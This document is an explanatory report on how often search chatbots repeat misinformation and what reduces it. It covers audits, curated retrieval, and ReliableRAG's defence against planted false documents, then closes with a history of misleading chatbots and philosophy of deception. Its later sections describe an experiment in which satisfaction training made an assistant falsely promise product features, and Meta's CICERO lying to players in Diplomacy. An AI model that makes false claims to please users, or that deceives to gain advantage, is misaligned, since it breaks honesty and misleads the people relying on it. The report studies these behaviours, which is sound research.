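A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of replies and z = 1.96, one standard formula (the Wilson interval) is

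limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For Claude, with p = 0.10 and n = 30, the interval is 0.145 ± 0.111, or about 3.5% to 26%. Gemini's interval overlaps it, running from 7% to 34%, so the audit can't establish that Claude was better than Gemini. It can distinguish Claude from Pi, the chatbot with the highest rate, because Pi's interval runs from 39% to 73%.

Even these intervals are too narrow. The formula treats the replies as independent, but there are three replies for each claim, and a chatbot that has found a false page about a claim may repeat the error in all three. In the worst case, the 30 replies are equivalent to only ten independent ones, and Claude's interval would run from 2% to 40%.

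Changes in a single chatbot's rate over time are just as uncertain. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* notes that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17% in a year, a difference of three replies. Perplexity's change is too large to dismiss this way. The chatbot debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated 14 of 30 a year later, although the claims were different each time.

The broadcasters' study allows a firmer comparison over time because the BBC had run a similar test several months earlier. Between the BBC's two rounds, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The BBC considers this a real improvement but still judges the chatbots unreliable for news.

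### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

A chatbot's failure rate is more informative when compared with that of a search engine, which is the alternative for most people. NPR entered its 30 questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and examined the first page of results. A results page failed if its only relevant links repeated the false narrative uncritically.

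| Tool | Tested | Failed to challenge the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 replies | 12 (7%) |
| Search results | 120 first pages | 18 (15%) |
| AI summaries | 62 summaries | A higher share than search results |

NPR's standard was generous to both search engines and chatbots. A page of search results passed if it had one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, even if that link only gave background and the user would have had to pick it out from false ones. A chatbot's reply could pass even if it was muddled.

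The chatbots' lead of about 8 percentage points is uncertain. The margin of error is about 7 points if every result is treated as independent, and the real margin is wider because all the results concern the same 15 narratives. Yandex may also account for a large part of the lead. If 12 of the search engines' 18 failures were Yandex's, the other three would have failed on 6 of 90 pages, the same rate as the chatbots.

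The AI summaries still debunked most of the narratives, but Google's did much better than Bing's. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and most were right, whereas Bing showed one for fewer than half and most were wrong. After NPR sent Microsoft the failed questions, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Repeating the test would therefore give Bing a lower failure rate even if its remaining summaries had not improved, just as refusals lowered the chatbots' share of false answers in 2024.

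Google disputed the method. Its spokesperson, Davis Thompson, told NPR that the queries were "rare" and did not represent normal use, and that many of the failed responses still gave useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism.

Google is right that a test built from propaganda can't show how often its summaries mislead people in general. But the rarity of the questions doesn't explain why chatbots did better than summaries when both received questions from the same set. Rare questions are also where data voids occur, so a test of popular questions would miss most of the errors NPR was looking for. Summaries might still do as well as chatbots on ordinary questions, but finding out would require a separate test.

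The complaint about useful context is stronger for chatbots than for Google's own summaries. NPR found that chatbots sometimes affirmed a falsehood while also giving helpful information, but that summaries rarely did both. A summary that links to a good page can still mislead the many readers who read no further.

Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that if three quarters of a class got such questions right with a search engine, their teacher "would be ecstatic". Nobody in the test used a search engine, so it doesn't show whether people end up with more accurate beliefs after using a chatbot or a list of links.

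### What would measure everyday use

None of these rates estimates how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use. Most questions to chatbots aren't about false stories from the past month, and many aren't about the news. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, which Advanced Television cites, found that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news.

The everyday rate is an average over all the kinds of question people ask:

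everyday rate = Σ (share of questions of each kind × failure rate for that kind)

Audits have measured failure rates for a few kinds of question. Suzgun and colleagues, for example, found that chatbots given answer options correctly answered 88.1% of questions about the day's news. Calculating an everyday failure rate also requires each kind's share of all questions, and those shares are missing. In an invented example, 1% of questions concern a false claim that is spreading, and chatbots fail on 35% of those and 4% of the rest. The everyday failure rate would be 0.35% + 3.96%, or about 4.3%. Doubling the failure rate on spreading claims would raise the everyday rate by only about a third of a percentage point, although the change could matter a great deal during an election or a war.

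User surveys measure how many people think they have seen an error, not how often chatbots make them. Stanford HAI cites a finding that about half of the American adults who get news from chatbots have come across information they believed to be inaccurate. That half would include someone who noticed one error in a thousand answers but not someone who believed every error.

A proper estimate would start from a random sample of real conversations. Fact-checkers would examine each answer for false statements, and record whether the chatbot had searched the web and how much harm any errors could do. Outsiders would need access to the conversations, which the companies hold, and a way to protect users' privacy. Volunteers could donate their chat histories instead, but they may ask different questions from other users.

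The sample would have to be much larger than 30. If the true rate were 2%, measuring it to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 answers (1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005²). If one answer in 10,000 falsely accused someone of a crime, a random sample of 3,000 would still have only a 26% chance of including one, so researchers would also need audits that deliberately look for rare, serious errors.

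## What reduces false answers, and at what cost

### Restricting the search to vetted pages

NewsGuard audited voice assistants using 20 false claims, asking about each in three ways. ChatGPT Voice repeated the claim in 13 of 60 replies and Gemini Live in 14, but Amazon's Alexa+ never did. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that an Amazon executive pointed to the company's partnerships with the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. The executive also mentioned other safeguards, but Amazon doesn't disclose how much each contributes. Like NewsGuard's chatbot audits, this audit included no true claims.

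Still, the explanation is plausible, because a system that retrieves only vetted pages won't pick up a forum joke or a Pravda article. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a falsehood than when it succeeded.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, measured how much vetted material can help at best. They gave 15 models about 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. The models had to choose PolitiFact's rating from six options, ranging from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or reply that they had too little information. The researchers scored them from 0 to 1 using macro F1, which gives each rating equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one.

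*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 at fact-checking from memory alone. Step-by-step reasoning added 0.06 on average. When the researchers searched a collection of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and put the closest matches in the prompt, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

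Every summary in the collection ended with PolitiFact's verdict, though, and the right summary was among the top six results 98% of the time, so the models mostly had to find a verdict and copy it. Ordinary web search gave GPT-4o much of the same gain, raising its score by 0.50, and 46% of its replies linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim. Google's models did worse with search than without it. Every claim in the test had a matching fact-check, so the results don't show how the models would handle claims that nobody had checked.

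### When the collection has no answer

A study from Iceland shows how gaps in the collection affect answers. The University of Iceland was preparing to relaunch Evrópuvefurinn, its information service about the European Union, before a referendum on resuming talks to join the EU, scheduled for 29 August 2026. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini models answer 287 questions twice, once from about 670 of the service's own articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

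| Reviewers' judgement | Vetted articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, if it answered | 89% | 85% |
| Used relevant sources, if it answered | 78% | 65% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The comparison in the last row is unfair because reviewers could flag the service's own articles only as outdated, and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. The small difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

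Experts wrote the articles between 2011 and 2013, during Iceland's previous attempt to join the EU. Suppose a user asks what Icelanders will vote on in August 2026. The articles explain the earlier application but contain nothing about the referendum that parliament approved in May 2026, so the model should reply that it doesn't have enough information, although a web search would easily find the referendum. The model usually did reply this way when the articles fell short. Of the replies that failed to answer, 87% said that the model lacked enough information.

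Suppose another user asks about the Maastricht criteria, the conditions for adopting the euro. The service has a good article on these, and one reviewer complained that a web answer had relied on a weaker source instead. A third user might ask how the membership talks are going. An article from 2012 could describe them as under way, and the model might give an outdated answer with a vetted source beside it. Reviewers flagged 18 of the service's articles as outdated.

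By a rough calculation, a chatbot drawing on the vetted articles would give about 43 accurate answers and 5 inaccurate ones per 100 questions (48.5 × 0.89 and 48.5 × 0.11). With the open web, it would give about 78 and 14. Switching to the web thus adds about 35 accurate answers and 8 or 9 inaccurate ones. That is worthwhile for casual questions, but not if an inaccurate answer does more than about four times as much harm as an accurate one does good.

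Adding articles would narrow the gap, but someone has to write them and keep them current. A compromise that takes less work is to let the model search the whole web and tell it which sites to prefer. Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions with and without a list of trusted sites in the prompt. The list raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%, so about four in five still went elsewhere. A developer who wants to keep a site out of the answers has to block it in the search tool.

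### Scoring what the search returns

A system can also retrieve widely and then judge what it has found, instead of excluding pages beforehand. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) describes one such method, designed for questions that require several facts. The example question is which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon was allowed to use after Leo Harris's handshake deal with Walt Disney. Two Wikipedia pages supply the answer, Donald Duck. A third document, which the researchers had a language model write, falsely states that the deal was for Mickey Mouse.

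The method has five steps:

1. A language model breaks every document into short facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934".
2. Another model gives each fact a credibility score from 0 to 10. It considers whether the subject and object exist, and then whether the relation between them is true.
3. The system ranks the facts by a mixture of relevance and credibility.
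4. A model builds chains of facts. At each point it either adds a highly ranked fact or stops because the chain already answers the question. The system develops several chains at once and keeps the most probable.
5. The best chains go into the prompt, and a model writes the answer from them.

The ranking in the third step uses the formula

reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

Jiang and colleagues got the best balance with α = 0.4. If both measures run from 0 to 1, a false fact with relevance 0.9 and credibility 0.1 scores 0.42 (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1). A true fact with relevance 0.8 and credibility 1 scores 0.92, so it ranks higher despite being less relevant. In the example, the first fact in the winning chain connects Harris's deal to Donald Duck, and the second gives the character's creation date.

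The researchers tested the method on three collections of 1,000 questions, adding a false document to the material for each question. These are the shares of exactly correct answers with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta:

| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no false document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
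| Removing low-scoring documents | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG without the scoring step | 37.8% | 30.1% | 17.2% |
| ReliableRAG, scores from a model | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

The results in the last row, which look like a complete defence, depend on knowing in advance which material was planted. The researchers set these "ideal" scores themselves, giving Wikipedia material a 10 and the planted material a 1. When a model assigned the scores, the method still beat ordinary retrieval by a wide margin. But most of that improvement remained without any scoring, so it probably came from breaking the documents into facts and building chains. The model's scores added about two percentage points on two collections and nothing on the third.

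The scoring model was better at judging whole documents than single facts. Given a randomly chosen Wikipedia document and a randomly chosen planted one, it would rate the Wikipedia document higher about 86% of the time. For single facts, the figure was 67%. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. Part of the drop is an artefact, because planted documents also contain true facts, and correctly giving these a high score looks like a mistake.

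Scoring also takes computing time, since a model has to process every fact in every document. Jiang and colleagues do this in advance, which suits a fixed collection. A search chatbot would have to score pages it has not processed before while the user waits.

### Who decides what is reliable

In ReliableRAG, the scoring model is instructed to rely on its internal knowledge, which retrieval is supposed to correct. A scorer trained before January 2026 might well give a low score to an accurate report of Maduro's capture, and the method would then remove the fact the user needed. The test could not reveal this problem because its true documents came from Wikipedia, which models have generally learned well.

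Lists made by people have gaps too. The trusted list in the Icelandic study came from a fact-checking project that a doctoral student had built with help from language models. It left out RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The service's web answers never cited RÚV, but the omission may not be the reason, because in a nearly identical run RÚV was cited 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. A strict version of the list, however, would have blocked RÚV altogether.

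Reviewers also bring their own views. The Icelandic reviewers flagged 27% of the citations to a broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in EU affairs may seem pro-EU, although the reviewers also objected to an article from the pro-European side. If a state-funded service blocked that broadcaster just before a referendum on the EU, critics could reasonably call the decision political. Filtering for reliability doesn't guarantee political balance. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources cited by OpenAI's search models leaned left, although NewsGuard rated nearly all of them as generally credible.

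Einarsson and colleagues suggest having independent experts label sources, or letting users choose which sites a search may use. Both would give more people a say in which sources a chatbot relies on, but if users choose, those who distrust the mainstream press could pick the sites most likely to mislead them.

### Admitting doubt, and saying so first

If the pages are poor, a chatbot can still avoid a false answer by declining to give one. Whether it should depends on how likely it is to be right. With p for that probability, b for the benefit of a correct answer and h for the harm of a wrong one, answering is better than abstaining when

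p × b > (1 − p) × h, which is the same as p > h / (b + h)

If a wrong answer about a medicine does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the chatbot should answer only when its answer is at least 90% likely to be correct. For a question about a film, where the harm and the benefit might be equal, 50% is enough.

Estimating p is difficult. Chatbots often sound sure when they are wrong, as ChatGPT did in the Tow Center's test of article excerpts. Abstaining is easier with a closed collection, because the model can check whether the text contains an answer without judging whether the text is true. The open web nearly always contains something that looks like an answer, and only about 1% of the Icelandic service's web replies said that the information was insufficient. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid refusals, since a chatbot that often declines to answer is less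 useful.

When sources disagree, the chatbot can report the disagreement. When asked about American tariff revenue, for example, Gemini could have given the range of figures it found and explained why they differed, instead of choosing the highest. The answer would have been a sentence or two longer. This works less well when one of the claims is fabricated, because reporting it as part of a disagreement makes it seem more credible than it is.

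A warning should also come before the claim it concerns. Meta AI's reply about Ukrainian soldiers in France began with the supposed report and raised no doubt until the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats". It repeated the doubt at the end. Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none but does little good if readers must first scroll through several repetitions of the falsehood.

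Moving the warning from the sixth paragraph to the top would have helped, but the reply would still have been inaccurate. Meta AI wrote that it could find no official confirmation, which wrongly suggests that the report was real but not yet verified. A good reply would have begun by saying that the story came from a video imitating the magazine Le Point, but Meta AI could have written that only after checking the video's source. NPR didn't test how readers understood the reply, so the effect of moving the warning is unmeasured.

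### Publishing a correction and asking again

Fact-checkers can fill a data void by publishing the missing page. Since February 2026, Full Fact has routinely asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing its article on that claim, and again afterwards. In the first five months it listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after, though a single entry can cover several models. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the list doesn't give an error rate.

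Some answers changed as Full Fact had hoped. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model had treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and all three gave corrected answers after the fact-check appeared. Grok had also described an AI-generated image of a Jewish charity's ambulances on fire as real, and later cited Full Fact's article to debunk it.

Five of the six later entries are errors that persisted. Two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as genuine, even though Grok and another Gemini model were by then using the fact-check. Gemini 3.1 Pro still called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. In the sixth entry, Grok made a new error. It had invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and after the fact-check it dropped the quotation but said that Mamdani was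 not the mayor.

The answers that cited Full Fact almost certainly improved because of its articles. Other answers may have changed because other outlets covered the story, or because chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next. Full Fact could separate these causes by delaying some of its articles at random and comparing the answers, but this would leave falsehoods uncorrected during the delay.

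OpenAI objected that Full Fact had run the test through a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images and videos. The second objection matters because most of the errors concerned pictures and footage, which a model may not have been able to see. Google complained that the Gemini models were out of date and reported that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were presumably already online.

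Even when this remedy works, people who ask about a claim while it is spreading get the uncorrected answer. A fact-checker also has to investigate each claim by hand.

### Fixing one query at a time

Companies can act faster by removing individual answers. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI summaries gave normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with a worrying result might conclude that they were healthy. Google removed the summaries for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and a similar question about liver function tests.

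The Guardian found that searching for "lft reference range", which abbreviates "liver function tests", still produced an AI summary. Storyboard18 reports that several hours later this and other variations no longer did, although Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that Google removed summaries for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that Google does not comment on individual removals.

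This kind of block applies to the words a user types. It doesn't change the web pages, the search ranking or the model, so the same mistake can return when a user words the question differently or uses another product. Bing's decision to stop producing summaries for the questions NPR had sent to Microsoft has the same weakness.

Broader blocks would catch more errors but also remove more good answers. If Google switched off summaries for all medical tests, nobody would see a summary with a misleading range for liver enzymes, but people would also lose the correct summaries and have to rely on the links below. Fixes for individual queries are useful in an emergency, but they do little for people whose questions nobody has reported.

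### Asking the chatbot to look again

Users can apply one remedy themselves. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, advises them to treat the chatbot's first answer as a warm-up and ask it to go back to the evidence. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he demonstrates this with a social media post blaming the company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. He pasted the post into Google's AI Mode, ignored the long reply, and asked, "What is the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play?" The first reply had largely restated the post, while the second set out the critics' case alongside Bowlero's argument that bowling centres need the income from parties.

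Caulfield keeps both questions in one conversation because the first gives context for the second. When he asked only the second, AI Mode responded as if he were deciding whether to go bowling.

Willison describes another of Caulfield's examples, a photograph that supposedly showed the American wartime pilot Shirley Slade. AI Mode usually identified the attribution as false but sometimes accepted it. When asked for the evidence for and against the attribution, it first called both sides compelling, then ended by firmly rejecting it. A user who read only the beginning of the answer would have thought the question was unresolved.

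The evidence for this advice goes beyond anecdotes, but others can check little of it. Caulfield ran over a thousand tests on AI Mode and graded the answers with a program he had built. He found that almost any neutral follow-up improved the answer on average, and that questions about evidence were the most useful for the kind of checking he teaches. He gives no figures for how much the answers improved. He graded relevance and completeness as well as accuracy, so a better grade could mean a fuller answer with just as many false statements.

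The wording of the follow-up seems to matter. In his newsletter, *The End(s) of Argument*, Caulfield (2025) concluded from what he called "a very minimal test" that "Are you sure?" is a bad follow-up. The technology company TELUS Digital tried the same words on four models with 200 maths and reasoning questions, eCommerceNews reports. Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its correct answers and fixed some wrong ones, but GPT-5.2 sometimes changed a correct answer to an incorrect one, according to Digital Journal. "Are you sure?" expresses doubt without giving the model anything new to examine, whereas a request for evidence can trigger another search. The TELUS questions didn't require web pages, so they don't test that explanation.

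A second look also has limits that no wording can remove. Pagadala and colleagues found that a wrong answer earlier in a conversation can make a model less accurate even when it has the right passage, so the warm-up that Caulfield recommends may sometimes do harm. In a data void, another search is likely to return the same false pages. The method takes only a minute, but users will do it only if they suspect an answer or care enough about it.

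## Whether such answers deceive, and how they compare with earlier chatbots

Chatbots have misled people since the 1960s. Early ones could mislead people about who or what was typing, while search chatbots mislead them about subjects such as telescopes, companies and politicians. Search chatbots also add links that make their false claims look well sourced.

### What earlier chatbots led people to believe

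| System | What someone could wrongly believe | Who intended it |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, 1966 | A person, or a program that understood them, was replying | Nobody, although its maker designed it to seem attentive |
| PARRY, 1972 | A psychiatric patient was replying | The researchers, for an experiment |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | A 13-year-old boy was replying | Its programmers, for a contest |
| Tay, 2016 | The Holocaust did not happen | Not Microsoft, although some users set out to make Tay write offensive things |
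| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | The chatbot was a plumber, or Donald Trump was still president | Apparently nobody |
| Bard, 2023 | The James Webb telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system | Apparently nobody |
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | The clothing company Gap had an operating margin of 5.9% | Apparently nobody |

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built ELIZA to study typed conversation between people and machines. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how two rules could turn "It seems that you hate me" into a reply:

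what to look for: (0 YOU 0 ME)

what to reply: (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

Each 0 stands for any number of words, and the 3 stands for the third piece of the user's sentence, here "hate". The program can produce the reply "What makes you think I hate you" without any information about hatred.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA therefore made hardly any factual claims that could be false. Some people were still very hard to convince that no human was replying, and people wanted to be alone when they confided in it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Weizenbaum published an explanation of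 how the program worked so that readers would stop being dazzled by it.

PARRY imitated a man with paranoia. It classified each message as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, adjusted its scores for fear, anger and mistrust, and chose a reply from prepared lists. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…* (Colby and Hilf, 1972), eight psychiatrists each interviewed the program and a real patient by teletype. The researchers did not mention that one of the two was a program, to avoid irrelevant questions.

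They then sent transcripts to other experts, told them that one patient was a program, and asked which one. Of the 41 psychiatrists who replied, 21 chose correctly, as did 32 of 67 computer scientists. Colby and Hilf concluded that experts could not tell the difference. But with so few judges, the true success rate could have been as high as 66% for psychiatrists and 60% for computer scientists. PARRY also complained of crooked gambling at a racetrack, but a psychiatrist would have taken that as a possible symptom rather than as information about the track.

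The chatbot Eugene Goostman competed in contests based on the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with people and programs and try to tell them apart. At an event in London in June 2014, it convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Its programmers gave it the persona of a Ukrainian boy, which excused its mistakes in English and the gaps in its knowledge. The programmers plainly meant to fool the judges, but the judges had signed up for a contest in which programs are designed to pass as human.

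Microsoft's Tay, which talked to people on Twitter, is an early example of a chatbot that spread falsehoods about the world. In *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, Meyer (2022) recalls its Holocaust denial and misogyny, and how quickly Microsoft withdrew it. Users had led it to make such statements, partly by telling it to repeat their words. Its readers knew that it was a chatbot and had little reason to rely on it for history, so it probably offended far more people than it misinformed.

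BlenderBot 3 made false claims about itself as well as about the world. It told people it was a Christian and a plumber. Language Log's *Eliza reborn?* (2022) compared it to Weizenbaum's ELIZA after the chatbot recommended dialectical materialism, a Marxist philosophy, as a great way to relax. When a blog reader told it that Meta was inviting everyone to try BlenderBot 3, it replied that it might do so if it didn't have to go anywhere that weekend.

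Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that the chatbot had also repeated claims that Trump had not lost the 2020 US election, and had said that he was still president. The remark about the presidency had been true until January 2021, so an old web page or the model's memory could explain it. The election claim must have another origin because it was never true; perhaps a page or training text made the same claim. Neither Hearing nor Meyer traces the remarks to a source. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called some of the chatbot's offensive replies painful to see, but defended public demonstrations as necessary for building better systems.

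Google and Microsoft both introduced chatbots in February 2023 with publicity that contained factual errors, though it was clear to viewers that neither system was a person. In an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, although a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. In Microsoft's demonstration, Bing's chatbot summarised a quarterly report from Gap and gave the operating margin as 5.9% instead of the reported 4.6%.

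That change makes the errors harder to catch. Someone who suspects they are talking to a program can test it with an odd question, but a user could not have reliably learned which telescope came first by questioning Bard, and so needed outside information. Links can provide it, but only if the user opens them and the pages are accurate.

### Lying, deceiving, misleading and bullshit

Philosophers distinguish several ways of leaving people with false beliefs. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. The statement can still be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else,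 but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive the guards about the hiding place.

The philosopher Thomas Carson defines deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe to be true. On this definition, a failed attempt is not deception, and the deceiver doesn't have to believe the claim is false. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. Deception also doesn't require a false statement. If John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, she might reply that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call a true statement made to mislead a *palter*.

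The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true. According to a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a liar misrepresents the facts or their own beliefs about them, while a bullshitter may get the facts right but misrepresents their purpose in speaking. An example is a student who hasn't done the reading but talks in a seminar to sound informed.

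| Term | Does the speaker intend a false belief? | Does the audience end up with one? | What does the speaker believe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Yes | Not necessarily | That the statement is false |
| Deceiving (Carson) | Yes | Yes | Not that the belief is true |
| Misleading | Not necessarily | Yes | Anything |
| Bullshit | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Anything, because the truth doesn't matter to them |

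The table uses "deceive" only for intentional acts, as many philosophers do. Others accept that people can deceive by mistake. The dictionary's definition is the broadest: to cause someone to believe what is false. Under that definition, every chatbot that misinforms someone deceives them, but so does a red light that makes a white object look red.

### Testing the argument that search chatbots deceive

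The case for calling a false answer deceptive has four premises:

- The chatbot presents a statement as true.
- The statement is false.
- People come to believe it.
- Training rewarded the model for being believed.

The last premise does most of the work, because it would make the false belief more than an accident.

**Presenting a statement as true.** Under one common definition, making a statement requires a speaker to have beliefs about language and to intend the audience to recognise the words' standard use. A chatbot may have neither the beliefs nor the intention. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) connects the charge of bullshit with the view that chatbots cannot make genuine assertions at all. But a chatbot can present a statement as true without asserting it, just as a stopped clock can mislead people about the time without asserting anything. A search chatbot does this by giving plain declarative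 sentences to people looking for information. Warnings, such as the one Meta made BlenderBot 3's users acknowledge, weaken the presentation, while links strengthen it by suggesting that a source supports each sentence.

**The statement is false.** This premise leaves out true answers that mislead. When GPT-5 gave the correct birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. to a user who had assumed that he was dead, the answer could have passed a fact-check. A person who did that on purpose would be paltering. The argument would be better if this premise required only that the answer leave the user with a false belief.

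**People come to believe it.** This premise has the least evidence. Audits by NewsGuard, NPR and others count false replies, not the people who believe them. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) write in *AI Deception* that unsuspecting users often take chatbots' inventions for the truth. That is plausible, but how often it happens matters a great deal. BlenderBot 3's claim that Schaake was a terrorist deceived nobody in the conversation that made it famous, because King knew it was false. But if Wolf River's account of its cancelled contract is right, at least one customer believed Google's AI summary.

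**Training can reward convincing replies.** Many developers train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate or compare replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like those they preferred. Truth can affect these ratings, because a rater who notices an error can mark the reply down. Some search models also learn from rewards for correct answers, including the one that Lee and colleagues trained to look for gaps in its searches. *The Polite Liar* (2025) therefore overstates its case when it argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, and that truth has no influence on the reward. The risk of rewarding false replies is greatest where raters can't check them, because raters then reward whatever convinces them.

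### An experiment on rewarding satisfaction

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested that situation in *Machine Bullshit*. They simulated a shop in which a customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, and has to ask an AI assistant for the rest. Depending on the scenario, the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after training that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant told the customer that the product had the feature.

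| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| None | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training made the assistant far more likely to give the welcome answer whether or not it was true. To find out whether the model had also become confused about the facts, Liang and colleagues asked it about each feature in a multiple-choice format. They treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, p, and recorded its claim to the customer, y, as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With r for the correlation between the two, they defined

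bullshit index = 1 − |r|

If the model answers "yes" equally often to statements it rates as likely and unlikely, r is 0 and the index is 1. The index is close to 0 for an honest model, whose claims follow its beliefs, and also for a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs. This matches Frankfurt's distinction, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. Training raised the index by 0.285, and the researchers conclude that the model had mainly stopped reporting the truth, rather than lost track of it.

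"Belief" here means only the same model's answer to a differently worded question. The model may also have learned only to say "yes" to customers. Even after training, its claims depended somewhat on its information, since it promised the feature 30 percentage points less often when the product lacked it. The models were small and old, and the shop had no web search.

Still, the experiment shows that rewarding an assistant for satisfying users can produce false claims in a predictable direction. False claims rose most when the assistant had no information. A search chatbot is in a similar position when its search finds nothing useful, and one trained mainly to please would be more likely to make something up than to admit that it found nothing. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether commercial search chatbots have been trained this way, because companies do not publish the full details of their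 rewards.

### Whether deception requires intent

If deception must be intentional, a chatbot can deceive only if it has intentions. Some philosophers think it might have them. Park and colleagues point to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, whether the system is made of neurons or circuits. According to one version, a system has a belief or a desire if it is disposed to act accordingly, and language models produce patterns of text that are easiest to predict by assuming the models have goals. Other functionalists require more, such as internal representations that have meaning and cause behaviour. Critics reply that a language model is only role-playing, or only predicting words without understanding them.

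Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of achieving some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals, only a regular pattern of behavior that its training or function explains. Their clearest example is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to help England defend it. After its servers failed for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The false promise helped it win the game, and the girlfriend story may have helped by making it seem human.

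The definition is useful for reducing harm because an outsider can test for a pattern without a theory of mind. But nearly every system serves some purpose besides truth, so the definition's strictness depends on how "systematically" is interpreted. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, uses a narrower definition that requires the false belief to benefit the system. CICERO would meet that requirement, but a search chatbot that gives the wrong year for a film gains nothing obvious from the mistake.

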